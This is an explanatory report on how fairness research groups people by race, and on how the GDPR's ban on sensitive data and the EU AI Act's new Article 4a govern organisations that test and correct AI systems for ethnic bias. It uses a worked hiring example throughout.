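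*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) reviews 60 papers on fairness and race from the first three years of the FAccT conference. Twenty-four of them defined specific racial categories, using 14 different schemes between them. The most common scheme, used in 11 papers, was Black and white. Only three of the 24 disclosed how they classified multiracial people: one labelled them "mixed", one put them under "other", and one left them out.

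Nine of the 24 papers gave a reason for their categories, and some of those reasons match the conjectures. Sorelle Friedler and colleagues, who compared fairness methods in 2019, explained that some algorithms accept only two groups, so they coded the privileged group as 1 and everyone else as 0. Kearns and colleagues limited an audit to two attributes, the percentages of white and Black people in a community, to keep the computation manageable. Another team merged racial groups that rarely appeared in its Twitter data to make its statistics more robust. Technical limits and small samples therefore drove some decisions, but how often is unknown because the other 15 papers gave no reason.

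Simson and colleagues faced this technical limit too. For the FairGround experiments, they reduced every attribute to two groups because some of the seven correction methods they tested could not handle more. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) reviews a recent method that still works only for a protected attribute with two values, although it outperforms various earlier methods and comes with a mathematical guarantee.

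Small samples are a harder problem because better software cannot solve it. In a group of ten people, one decision changes the group's rate by ten percentage points. Wang notes that estimates of gaps between groups can also be statistically biased when a group is small. New York City's rule on bias audits of automated hiring tools therefore lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. American Indian and Alaska Native people are about 2.9% of the US population but about 22% of Alaska's, so their share of the data could easily fall below such a threshold for a national employer but would not for an Alaskan one.

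A small sample is a good reason to be cautious about a result, but a weak reason to remove people from the data. Simson and colleagues recommend reporting results for small groups with a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval. Wang suggests adding interviews and other qualitative evidence when a group is too small for statistics. Neither proposal helps much with training a model on a handful of records, but both would let readers know that the group exists.

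### Responses since 2024

Researchers have done more to address criticism of poor documentation than criticism of two-group analysis. FairGround's software prepares each dataset in a fixed, published way and records how many groups an attribute had before any merging, but it still merges groups by default when a user asks for data in two-group form. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes CIRCSheets, a form on which developers document how they chose racial categories and assigned people to them.

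Grazioso and colleagues extend the standard group fairness measures to any number of groups and to decisions with more than two outcomes, such as credit tiers, and provide an open-source library that computes them. They treat each combination of attributes, such as sex and race, as its own group. In experiments, they compare these measures with the usual shortcut of taking one outcome at a time and lumping the rest together, and find that the shortcut distorts the assessment.

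Some new papers still reduce protected attributes to two groups. *FairSHAP* (2025) notes that race naturally has several classes but then divides people into a privileged and an unprivileged group. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), which tests fairness methods on artificial data generated under a formal privacy guarantee, removes everyone who is neither African-American nor Caucasian from the COMPAS data and sorts defendants by age into those from 25 to 45 and everyone else. These two examples are weak evidence of how common the practice now is. Simson and colleagues checked which datasets and attributes researchers used in papers from 2023, but not how those papers grouped people.

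## What does the GDPR allow someone who wants to test for discrimination?

The COMPAS dataset records race, but an employer in the EU that wants to test its own shortlist for discrimination usually has no such data. It may not collect the data unless an exception in Article 9 of the GDPR covers its test. It also needs a legal basis, which the GDPR requires for any use of personal data.

### What Article 9 bans

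Article 9(1) prohibits processing special category data, which includes data on ethnic origin, religion, philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health and sex life, as well as biometric data used to identify someone. The GDPR defines "processing" very broadly, to include collecting, storing and consulting data. So without an exception, the employer would break the law by asking for applicants' ethnicity on its application form, even if it never ran the test. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

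The ban is partly meant to prevent discrimination. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius quote a 1973 resolution of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, which advised against recording information that might lead to unfair discrimination. A recruiter who does not know an applicant's religion cannot hold it against them. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes this as preventive protection, but adds that the ban may cause problems where sensitive data are strictly necessary to detect discriminatory effects. The ban works best against a prejudiced person reading files, and does little against a model that has learned to favour northern postcodes.

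The GDPR's ban differs little from the earlier one in Article 8(1) of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which did not mention genetic or biometric data and referred to sex life but not sexual orientation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, treats the two bans as similar and interprets them together. A European organisation that wanted to test for ethnic discrimination in 2005 would therefore have faced much the same obstacle under the national law that implemented the directive.

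### Does guessed ethnicity count?

The employer might hope to avoid the ban by guessing ethnicity from surnames and postcodes, which it already has. When the EU had just adopted the GDPR, it was unclear what the rules on sensitive data covered. *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) set out a minimal interpretation, under which the rules about profiling cover only algorithms that use explicitly sensitive data, and a wider one, under which they also cover algorithms that use data correlated with it. The paper pointed out that in a large enough dataset it may be impossible to find and exclude every correlated column.

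The CJEU has since moved much closer to the wider reading. Its 2022 judgment in case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests. The state ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. The declarations did not mention sexual orientation, but a reader could often work it out from the partner's name. The CJEU held that publishing data from which someone can deduce sexual orientation is processing of special category data.

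The Court refused to read Article 9 more narrowly for health and sexual orientation than for ethnic origin and religion, because doing so would weaken the protection. The article refers to data "revealing" ethnic origin or religion but to data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" suggests a more direct link. For ethnicity, the broad reading was never in much doubt, since the text already uses the broader word, "revealing".

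In a later case about Meta (2023), the Court held that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the organisation was trying to obtain it. *Lindenapotheke* (2024) applied this to a German pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon. Customers entered a name, a delivery address and details of the medicine. The pharmacist could not be sure that the customer was the one who was ill, since people also buy medicine for their families. The Court still held that the order data were health data, because it was enough that the medicine was probably for the customer.

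This leaves little room for guessing applicants' ethnicity. Suppose the employer's software estimates from an applicant's surname and postcode that she has an 80% chance of belonging to the ethnic minority. The guess concerns an identifiable person and is about her ethnic origin. Article 9 therefore applies, even though the guess will be wrong for one in five such applicants and the employer has a good purpose. Before the 2023 and 2024 judgments, Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius had concluded that an organisation may not infer its applicants' ethnicity if it may not ask for it.

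It is less clear what the rulings mean for data the employer already holds. If a partner's name can reveal a special category, then in principle so can an applicant's surname, photograph or mother tongue. Taken literally, that would mean that ordinary recruitment needs an exception from Article 9. None of the three judgments goes that far, and it is uncertain when using such data requires an exception. An audit that deliberately sorts surnames into ethnic groups falls much more clearly under Article 9.

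The UK, which has left the EU, takes a different approach to inferred data. According to *May you inadvertently be processing special category data*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq, the UK regulator's guidance takes into account whether an organisation intends to make the inference or to treat someone differently because of it, whereas the CJEU considers intention irrelevant. The difference hardly matters for a fairness audit, because an employer that guesses ethnicity to test its shortlist intends the inference.

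### Asking the applicants for consent

Article 9(2) lists the exceptions to the ban. In 2023, Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius published a detailed analysis of how these exceptions apply to testing for discrimination. It is now a chapter of van Bekkum's doctoral thesis, *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The first exception is explicit consent. The person must be properly informed and agree to a specific purpose by a clear statement or action, so a pre-ticked box is not enough. Consent must also be voluntary. According to the GDPR's preamble, consent is not a valid basis where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organisation. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, considers it problematic for employers to rely on the consent of current or future employees. An applicant may fear that leaving the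 ethnicity question blank will cost her the job. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that applicants' consent is therefore generally invalid. The same problem arises even if the employer would not punish a refusal, because applicants cannot know that.

They suggest a way round this: wait until the job has been filled, then ask the rejected applicants, who can refuse without hurting their chances. This could work for testing the employer's shortlist, because only a few of the 440 people on it will get the job and the employer can ask nearly everyone else. It works badly for testing the final hiring decision. The people hired are employees, whose consent is doubtful for the same reason as before, so the employer might know the ethnicity of everyone except those it chose.

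Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius also warn that the sample will not be representative if too many people refuse. How much this matters depends on who refuses. If only one in five minority applicants answered, but the shortlisted and the rejected were equally likely to do so, the employer's estimate would be imprecise but right on average. The estimate would be wrong if willingness to answer depended on the result, for example if half of all other applicants answered but only one in five rejected minority applicants did, perhaps because they suspected discrimination and wanted nothing more to do with the employer.

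| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted applicants who answer | 200 of 400 | 20 of 40 |
| Other applicants who answer | 200 of 400 | 32 of 160 |
| Shortlisting rate among those who answer | 50% | 38% |
| True shortlisting rate | 50% | 20% |

The employer would report a gap of 12 percentage points when the real one is 30. It could not detect the error from the answers alone.

Consent is more promising where people don't depend on the organisation. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius accept that it can lift the ban in many such settings, and they quote a European handbook on equality data by Timo Makkonen, who expected consent to become the most common basis for using sensitive data. A shop that asks customers about their ethnicity in an optional survey, with no effect on price or service, can rely on consent much more easily than an employer can. But customers can withdraw their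 consent at any time, and the shop may then have to delete their data.

### The other exceptions

Article 9(2)(e) lifts the ban for data that a person has manifestly made public, such as an applicant's posts about her faith on a public blog. The CJEU reads this exception narrowly. In the 2023 Meta case it held that people do not make their interests public simply by visiting a website. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his homosexuality at a public panel discussion. The Court held that this did not entitle Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation, gathered outside its platform, for personalised advertising.

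Even where the exception applies, it is a poor basis for a test. The employer would learn the religion only of applicants who publicise it, and they may fare quite differently from those who keep it private. The employer would also have to search online for applicants' religion, which would be hard to explain if one of them later complained of discrimination.

Employers can rely on the exception for employment and social security law, Article 9(2)(b), only where an EU or national law, or a collective agreement under national law, authorises the processing. Dutch law, for example, lets employers use health data to help sick employees return to work. In 2023 van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius knew of no law in any member state that authorised the use of special category data for auditing AI systems.

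Another exception covers legal claims. The employer could argue that it is testing its model to avoid being sued, but van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius follow commentators on the GDPR who think the exception requires an actual claim or a sign that one is imminent. The odd result is that an employer facing a discrimination case may have grounds to examine its applicants' ethnicity, but an employer trying to prevent such a case does not.

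Article 9(2)(g) allows processing that is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest, and preventing discrimination very probably qualifies. But the processing must have a basis in EU or national law, and that law must be proportionate and include specific measures to safeguard people's rights. The EU's anti-discrimination directives do not authorise organisations to collect anyone's ethnicity and contain no safeguards for such data. One can still argue with some force that they supply the legal basis, because an organisation can hardly obey a ban on indirect discrimination without checking for it. In 2013, while the GDPR was still a draft, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights suggested stating explicitly that organisations may collect special category data to combat discrimination, but the legislators did not adopt the suggestion.

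The last relevant exception, Article 9(2)(j), covers scientific research and statistics. It too needs a basis in EU or national law. Article 89 also requires safeguards such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, and researchers must use anonymous data if that serves their purpose. Several countries have general laws that provide the legal basis. Section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets organisations use special category data for research or statistics without consent, provided the data are necessary and the organisation's interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned.

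A university team that audits a German employer's model with the employer's cooperation therefore has a reasonable case that its work is research. The employer has a weaker case if it runs the audit itself, because checking its own compliance with the law is not obviously research. It might argue that the audit counts as statistics, but it is unclear whether a regulator would agree.

### Sex, age and the limits on collecting

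Sex and age are not special categories, so the employer does not need an Article 9 exception to test for sex or age discrimination. It still needs a legal basis under Article 6, as every use of personal data does. For a private company the most plausible is "legitimate interests". The company must have a genuine interest, the data must be necessary for it, and the applicants' own interests must not outweigh it. An employer that wants to know whether its software rejects women more often than men should usually be able to meet that test. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius caution that information about age or gender can in some circumstances count as health, biometric or genetic data, which would bring it under Article 9.

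Article 6 applies to special category data as well as Article 9, so an employer that found a valid exception for ethnicity would still need a legal basis under Article 6, most likely legitimate interests again.

The data minimisation rule in Article 5 requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. An employer that wants to compare ethnic groups needs some information about ethnicity, so the rule affects only how much it collects and how long it keeps it. People often cite the rule as a reason for not collecting ethnicity at all, which is right if the purpose is to choose whom to hire, since ethnicity is irrelevant to that. In C-184/20 the CJEU explained that processing is necessary if nothing less intrusive would reasonably achieve the aim just as effectively. It added that a public authority cannot justify an intrusion by its lack of resources.

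A less intrusive option for the employer might be to collect ethnicity data from only a sample of applicants. A random quarter of them would include about 200 people from the majority and 50 from the minority. If the sample showed the true rates of 50% and 20%, the margin of error on the 30-point gap would be about plus or minus 13 percentage points. That is enough to establish that the employer shortlists the two groups at very different rates, so a regulator could fairly ask why it needed everyone's ethnicity.

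A sample might miss the difference between the two minority communities, whose shortlisting rates are 35% and 5%. A quarter of the second community is 25 people, of whom one or two would be on the shortlist, too few for a reliable rate. Testing small groups properly takes more people and finer categories, both of which make the processing more intrusive. An employer that recorded only "majority" and "minority" in order to minimise data would miss the difference between the two communities, which is the most important finding here.

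### Auditing compared with training

Auditing a model and training one both need an exception under Article 9, but an audit fits the exceptions more easily. It compares existing results for one set of people and produces a few percentages, after which the employer can delete the ethnicity data. The GDPR's preamble describes processing for statistical purposes as producing aggregate results that nobody uses to make decisions about a particular person, and a one-off audit comes close to that description.

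Correcting bias during training is harder to justify than an audit. The employer would need the ethnicity of everyone in its training records, including people who applied years ago and were never told that their applications would be used to build software. The result is a model that will make or inform decisions about other people, rather than a set of statistics. Necessity is also harder to show. If an audit shows that postcode causes the gap, the employer would have to explain why dropping postcode and testing again would not be enough. Setting a separate cut-off for each group would also require every new applicant's ethnicity.

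*Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR*, a set of lecture slides by Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), gives the example of the Dutch education agency, which used age, type of education and distance to select students for checks on their grants. These variables can stand in for ethnicity, so the slides suggest testing how well they predict it, alone or combined. This test is an audit, since it changes nobody's result. But whoever runs it needs the real ethnicity of at least some students and must build a model that guesses ethnicity, and the CJEU's case law covers such guesses when they concern identifiable people.

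### How much room is left?

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that the GDPR hinders organisations that want to use special category data to prevent discrimination by AI. Organisations can sometimes obtain valid consent. Otherwise they need an EU or national law that permits the use, and Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius found none in force in the EU in 2023. The EU AI Act has since added its own exception. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* similarly expects that the conditions for using special category data will rarely be met in recruitment.

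Some specialists in equality law, including Lilla Farkas and Katayoun Alidadi, appear to suggest that data protection law does not prevent collecting data to fight discrimination. One of them writes of a need to "myth bust" the belief that it does. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who cite these specialists, looked for a detailed legal argument for that view and did not find one.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different activities in mind. The equality specialists write about equality data in general, including official statistics and voluntary surveys, for which the GDPR has workable exceptions. The stricter reading seems right for a company that wants to know how its software treated each named applicant last month, at least where no special law provides an exception. That reading is weaker for research, because general laws like the German one leave outside researchers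 more room than the 2023 conclusion suggests.

Uncertainty about what the GDPR allows is itself an obstacle to testing. A company that tests its model under an optimistic reading of the law risks a fine, and its own records of the test would document the breach. If it does not test, it risks a discrimination claim, but an applicant will find that hard to prove without data on protected attributes. A cautious lawyer would therefore probably advise against testing.

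### National laws that allow testing

The GDPR lets countries write the missing law themselves, and the UK did so while it was still in the EU. Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018 contains a condition on equality of opportunity or treatment, which rests on the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest. It lets an organisation use data on racial or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, health and sexual orientation if this is necessary to check whether groups receive equal opportunity or treatment, with a view to promoting or maintaining that equality.

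In the UK our employer could therefore put an ethnicity question on a monitoring form and compare shortlisting rates without relying on consent. The law sets some limits:

- The organisation may not use the data for measures or decisions about a particular person.
- The processing must not be likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress.
- Anyone can stop the organisation from using their data by giving written notice.
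- The organisation must have a policy document that explains how it complies and how long it keeps the data.

The first limit allows auditing but not decisions about individuals. An employer may count how many minority applicants its model shortlisted, but it may not use the monitoring form to apply a lower cut-off to one of them. How the limit applies to training is less clear. An employer that trains a model with the ethnicity column and then runs it without that column does not use the form to decide about the people who filled it in, but the form does affect later applicants. The condition also does not cover political opinions or trade union membership, so British organisations need another exception to test for discrimination on those grounds.

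Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius believe that the UK was the only member state ever to adopt such an exception. They list similar exceptions outside the EU in Bahrain, Curaçao, Ghana, Jersey, Sint Maarten and South Africa. The UK made its law under the GDPR, so other member states could have passed an equivalent at any time since 2018 without new EU legislation.

Finnish law obliges public authorities, employers and education providers to assess how far they achieve equality in what they do. That duty could perhaps serve as the legal basis that Article 9 requires for using special category data, though van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius do not know whether Finland meant it to cover audits of AI systems. In 2020 the Dutch minister for legal protection told parliament that the government intended to let developers of algorithmic models use special category data, in specific cases, as far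 as they needed it to counter discrimination. When van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote about this in 2023, the Netherlands still had no such exception.

### Breeze and NAV

In the same year, the Dutch company behind the dating app Breeze came under a duty that it had no obvious way to fulfil. The app shows each user a limited selection of profiles and sets up a meeting when two people like each other. Its algorithm chooses profiles partly based on earlier likes. If users tend to pass over people from an ethnic minority, the algorithm learns to show those people less often. They then receive fewer likes, which makes the next predictions even worse for them. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius use Breeze in their slides as an example of such a feedback loop.

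Breeze suspected that its algorithm disadvantaged users with dark skin or a non-Dutch background, and it asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, for a ruling on its own conduct. In September 2023 the Institute found the suspicion justified and decided that Breeze was both allowed and obliged to prevent this discrimination. The Institute's rulings are not binding, but organisations usually follow them.

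Breeze did not hold data on its users' ethnicity. It can still change the algorithm, for example by giving less weight to past likes or by reserving some places for overlooked profiles. These changes help anyone the algorithm neglects, so the gap should shrink if minority users are among them. But the company cannot tell from its own records how large the gap was or whether the change closed it. It might do too little, or make matches worse for everyone without helping minority users.

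Breeze has an option that the employer lacks, because its users are customers. It could ask them to state their ethnicity for testing only and make clear that their answer will not affect whom they meet. Consent on those terms could well be valid as long as people can use the app without answering. Breeze would then have to deal with uneven response rates, since frequent users who do well on the app may be happy to help, while those who rarely get a date may already have deleted it.

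Public bodies face a further restriction. NAV, the Norwegian welfare agency, wanted to use machine learning to predict how long people would stay on sick leave. Norwegian law normally requires the employee, the employer and NAV to meet within 26 weeks, unless a meeting is clearly unnecessary, and NAV hoped that a prediction would help its staff decide who needed one. Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area. NAV took the project to the Norwegian data protection authority's regulatory sandbox, where the regulator advises selected projects on how the law applies to them. One question was what legal basis NAV had for testing whether such a model treated groups fairly.

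In its early 2022 report, the sandbox found that NAV had a legal basis for using the model to support its staff's decisions, but it was much less certain that the law allowed the agency to develop the model from the records of people who had been on sick leave. A fairness test resembles development more than use because it needs those same records. Comparing ethnic groups would also require information that NAV had no reason to collect for handling sick leave.

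A private company unsure of its legal basis could argue that testing serves its legitimate interests. The GDPR does not let public authorities rely on that basis when they carry out their tasks, so NAV has to find its legal basis in legislation.

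## What did the EU AI Act change, and what may change next?

In 2023, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius knew of no law in force in the EU that let organisations use special category data to test AI systems for discrimination. Since 27 July 2026, Article 4a of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has let organisations use such data to find and correct bias in AI systems. They don't need the consent of the people concerned, but they must meet strict conditions.

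### The exception of 2024

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which include software that selects job applicants. Article 10(2) requires the provider of a high-risk system, the body that develops it, to examine its training, validation and testing data for bias and take measures against any bias it finds. The duty covers biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The deployer, the body that uses the system, has no such duty. An employer that builds its own shortlisting model is both provider and deployer, so the duty applies to it.

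Providers can hardly look for ethnic bias without data on ethnicity, so Article 10(5) would have let providers of high-risk systems "exceptionally" use special category data where strictly necessary to meet their duty to look for bias. But the European Union's amending regulation deleted paragraph 5 six days before Article 10 was due to apply on 2 August 2026, so no provider could ever rely on it. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) analyses the paragraph clause by clause, and most of the analysis still applies because the new Article 4a(1) repeats the old conditions almost word for word.

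### Grounds and starting date

The GDPR's exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in law, which Article 4a supplies. In recital 9 of the amending regulation's preamble, the legislators state that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination and other harms. They add that bias can also come from what deployers do, and from systems that are not high-risk. Their example is software that scores applications for public permits or licences, where bias can keep some groups from using public services.

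An organisation therefore no longer has to argue that the anti-discrimination directives imply a permission. The CJEU could still find Article 4a disproportionate, since a preamble does not bind the Court, but that seems unlikely. When the Court struck down the Data Retention Directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it objected that the directive lacked precise limits, and Article 4a has many.

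Article 4a already applies because the legislators put it in Chapter I of the Act, not in Chapter III with the rules for high-risk systems, which begin later. Read literally, the Act's timetable makes all of Chapter I apply from 2 February 2025, almost 18 months before Article 4a existed. The sensible reading is that organisations could first rely on it on 27 July 2026 and that it does not excuse anything they did earlier. Recital 9 points instead to the day the Act began to apply, generally 2 August 2026. Both dates have passed, so the difference matters only to someone who collected data in the six days between them.

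### The six conditions

An organisation that relies on Article 4a must meet all of these conditions:

- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not serve the purpose effectively.
- (b) Technical limits on re-use and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, protect the data.
- (c) Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation strictly controls and documents their access.
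- (d) The organisation does not transmit or transfer the data to other parties, or let them access it in any other way.
- (e) The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
- (f) The organisation's GDPR records explain why it was strictly necessary to use the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Van Bekkum notes that conditions (b) to (f) overlap with GDPR principles. However, the ban on access by other parties is stricter than the GDPR, which has no general rule against sharing data.

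Van Bekkum points out that, under the first condition, a provider may need the exception to produce the synthetic data that would make the exception unnecessary. Generating synthetic applicants with a realistic link between ethnicity and postcode requires a sample of real applicants with both recorded.

Article 4a only lifts the ban on processing special category data. The rest of the GDPR still applies, including the requirement of a legal basis under Article 6.

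### Deployers and other AI systems

Article 10(5) covered only providers of high-risk systems. Van Bekkum criticised this limit because discrimination often depends on where and how an organisation uses a system. For example, a Greek company that rents out recruitment software may know little about the applicants of a Dutch employer that uses it, and under the old text the employer had no exception of its own.

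He also reads Article 10(5) as covering only the datasets used to develop a system. On that reading, a provider could not collect sensitive data to look for bias in the finished model, or for bias that arises when someone uses it in a new setting. He thinks the legislators chose this to stop providers from continuously monitoring systems with sensitive data.

Article 4a(2) removes much of both limits. It extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They must meet the same six conditions, and the biases must be of the kinds that Article 10(2) covers. Paragraph 2 does not mention datasets, so it seems to cover tests of a system's actual results. Paragraph 1 is still linked to Article 10(2), so van Bekkum's narrow reading still applies to it.

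| Who wants to test what | Article 10(5) (2024) | Article 4a (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Employer that built its own model, testing the training data | Yes | Yes, paragraph 1 |
| The same employer, testing last month's shortlist | Probably not | Yes, paragraph 2, as deployer |
| Employer that rents its software, testing its shortlist | No | Yes, paragraph 2 |
| Dating app such as Breeze, testing whom it shows to whom | No | Yes, paragraph 2 |
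| Employer whose recruiters choose by hand | No | No |
| University team that builds a model only for research | No | Probably not |

Breeze benefits greatly from the change. Dating apps are not on the Act's high-risk list, so the company could not have used Article 10(5) even after the Dutch equality body told it to prevent discrimination. Paragraph 2 now covers it. The legislators also mention particular concern about systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, and this kind of feedback led Breeze's algorithm to neglect some users.

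Article 4a covers only bias in AI systems, so it doesn't help an employer whose staff draw up the shortlist by hand. The employer may record ethnicity to check its software but not to check its recruiters, even if the recruiters discriminate more. If it later trains a model on the recruiters' decisions, those decisions become training data and Article 4a(1) lets it examine them. The article may not cover simple software either, such as a risk score that officials wrote themselves, with points for age and distance from home, even though such a score can discriminate as much as a trained model. Van Bekkum explains that the Act's definition of an AI system depends mainly on the ability to infer outputs from inputs, which seems to exclude traditional programs that follow hand-written rules, though the context can change the answer.

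Under its last sentence, paragraph 2 creates no obligation to detect or correct bias. A deployer that would rather not know how its software treats minority applicants can therefore choose not to check without breaching the paragraph. Other duties still apply, such as the ban on indirect discrimination, and an equality body can still reach the conclusion it reached about Breeze.

### The dispute over "strictly"

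The European Commission proposed Article 4a in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify the AI Act. Its draft extended the exception to deployers and other systems, and required the use of special category data to be "necessary" rather than "strictly necessary".

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in a joint opinion on 20 January 2026, which the National Law Review summarised. They did not reject the extension, but they wanted the legislators to restore the standard of strict necessity and to allow sensitive data to be used outside high-risk systems only where bias could do serious enough harm. The conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* also record a call for strict limits.

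The authorities largely got what they asked for. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted a position on 13 March that reflected some of their concerns, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Parliament adopted its own position on 26 March, and the two reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. Parliament then approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. "Strictly necessary" now appears in both paragraphs, and paragraph 2 also specifies which biases are serious enough.

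It is hard to say how much the word "strictly" changes for an ordinary company, because the CJEU already applies a demanding test of necessity. Van Bekkum thinks the word adds a requirement that an organisation specify which bias it is looking for, and explain how the test will help prevent discrimination and why no less intrusive method would do. He expects providers to find this difficult, because measuring a gap between groups is much easier than showing that the measurement will prevent discrimination.

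The word "strictly" was harder to drop for police forces. They handle personal data under a separate EU directive, which allows them to use special category data only where strictly necessary. A looser standard in the AI Act would have conflicted with that directive.

### Testing the employer's shortlist

Suppose the employer with 1,000 applicants suspects a gap but has no data on ethnicity. Because its shortlist comes from a finished model, the employer should rely on paragraph 2, as the deployer of a high-risk system.

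The employer must first consider other data. It could use the share of minority residents in each postcode area to estimate the gap, but the people who apply to one employer may differ from the people who live around them. Van Bekkum makes this point about the Dutch education agency, whose students did not necessarily resemble the general population of their postcodes. The employer could also feed the model invented applicants who differ only in postcode. This would reveal the preference for the north of the city, but not how many real minority applicants it affects. So the employer has a reasonable case that it needs real data.

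A sample of the applicants may again be enough, and van Bekkum mentions power analysis, the standard method for finding the smallest sufficient one. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the true shortlisting rates of the two groups and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of people sampled. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the employer needs roughly

$$\frac{|p_1 - p_2|}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}} \ge 2.8$$

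With the true rates of 50% and 20%, a random sample of about 100 applicants is enough, since it would contain around 80 people from the majority and 20 from the minority. If the rates were 50% and 40%, the employer would need about 1,200, more than the number who applied. The strictly necessary amount of data therefore depends on the size of the gap, which the employer is running the test to find out. It could defend starting with a small sample and asking more people if the result is unclear, provided its records explain the plan.

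The employer then has to obtain the data. Article 4a lets it ask people for their ethnicity but does not oblige anyone to answer, so the problem of uneven response remains. The employer could instead guess ethnicity from surnames. Article 4a also covers such guesses, but the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and van Bekkum cites *Jyske Finans*, a 2017 judgment in which the CJEU held that a single criterion cannot determine someone's ethnic origin. Scholars disagree about whether organisations should let people state their own ethnicity or apply fixed criteria, and van Bekkum knows of no settled practice.

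The employer may also want to hire a specialist to run the test, but the conditions forbid access by "other parties", and the Act does not define the phrase. The GDPR's definition of a "third party" excludes contractors who handle data on an organisation's behalf. If "other parties" has the same meaning, the employer can store the file with a cloud company and use an outside auditor who works under its instructions. If it has a wider meaning, the employer must do everything itself, which would be difficult for a small firm.

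Once the test is finished, the employer can keep the percentages, because they are no longer data about identifiable people. But it should be careful with very small groups. In the example, only five people from the second minority community were shortlisted, and a colleague might be able to name them.

The employer will probably rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis under Article 6. Van Bekkum argues that protecting fundamental rights meets the test for such interests, which the CJEU clarified in a 2024 judgment about the Dutch tennis association. The employer must tell applicants about the bias testing and let them object, and if many object, the sample may no longer be representative. A public body like NAV would still need a legal basis in legislation, and it is unclear whether Article 4a would be enough, since it permits testing but does not assign the task to anyone.

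### Correcting the model

If the test confirms the gap, the employer may want to use ethnicity data to retrain its model. As the model's provider, it can rely on paragraph 1, which covers correcting bias as well as detecting it.

It would have to show that simpler corrections, such as dropping the postcode column, fail. If most of the gap then returns through other columns, such as the applicant's school, it has a much better argument for using ethnicity in training. The condition on other data helps a little, because it rules out using ethnicity only if other data would serve the purpose "effectively". A correction that removes the gap but makes the model useless at finding good candidates is arguably not effective.

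Žliobaitė and Custers's method fits the article well because it needs ethnicity only in the training records. After training, the employer can test the corrected model and delete the ethnicity data.

Applying a separate cut-off to each group, as Hardt and colleagues propose, fits badly with Article 4a. The employer would need ethnicity data for as long as it used the model, so it could never finish correcting the bias and delete the data. It would also use the data for every application, which is hard to describe as processing them "exceptionally". Article 4a also gives the employer no protection against a claim of direct discrimination.

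The deletion rule is awkward even for the simpler method. Neither the Act nor its preamble defines bias or sets a threshold below which bias counts as corrected. If retraining reduces the gap from 30 percentage points to 5, the employer could reasonably consider the bias corrected and delete the data, or keep the data and try again. The pool of applicants may change by next year, but an employer that has deleted the data cannot check whether the correction still works without collecting new data and justifying them again.

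### When testing becomes a duty

When Article 4a took effect, bias testing was optional for everyone. Providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment software, must examine their data for bias from 2 December 2027. The legislators postponed this duty from 2 August 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For high-risk systems covered by existing product safety law, the duty starts on 2 August 2028. The legislators explain in recital 9 that they made the permission in Article 4a apply early so that providers could prepare lawfully.

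The delay affects which legal basis providers can use. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible one, since Article 10(2) requires providers to look for bias. Until that duty starts, a private provider will probably have to rely on legitimate interests, and applicants can object to processing on that basis. From December 2027, the employer can invoke the obligation when it examines its training data, but not when it tests its shortlist as a deployer, because paragraph 2 creates no duty.

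The duties apply to a system already in use before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that introduces its model in early 2027 and leaves it unchanged may therefore never have to examine it. Public authorities must make their high-risk systems comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

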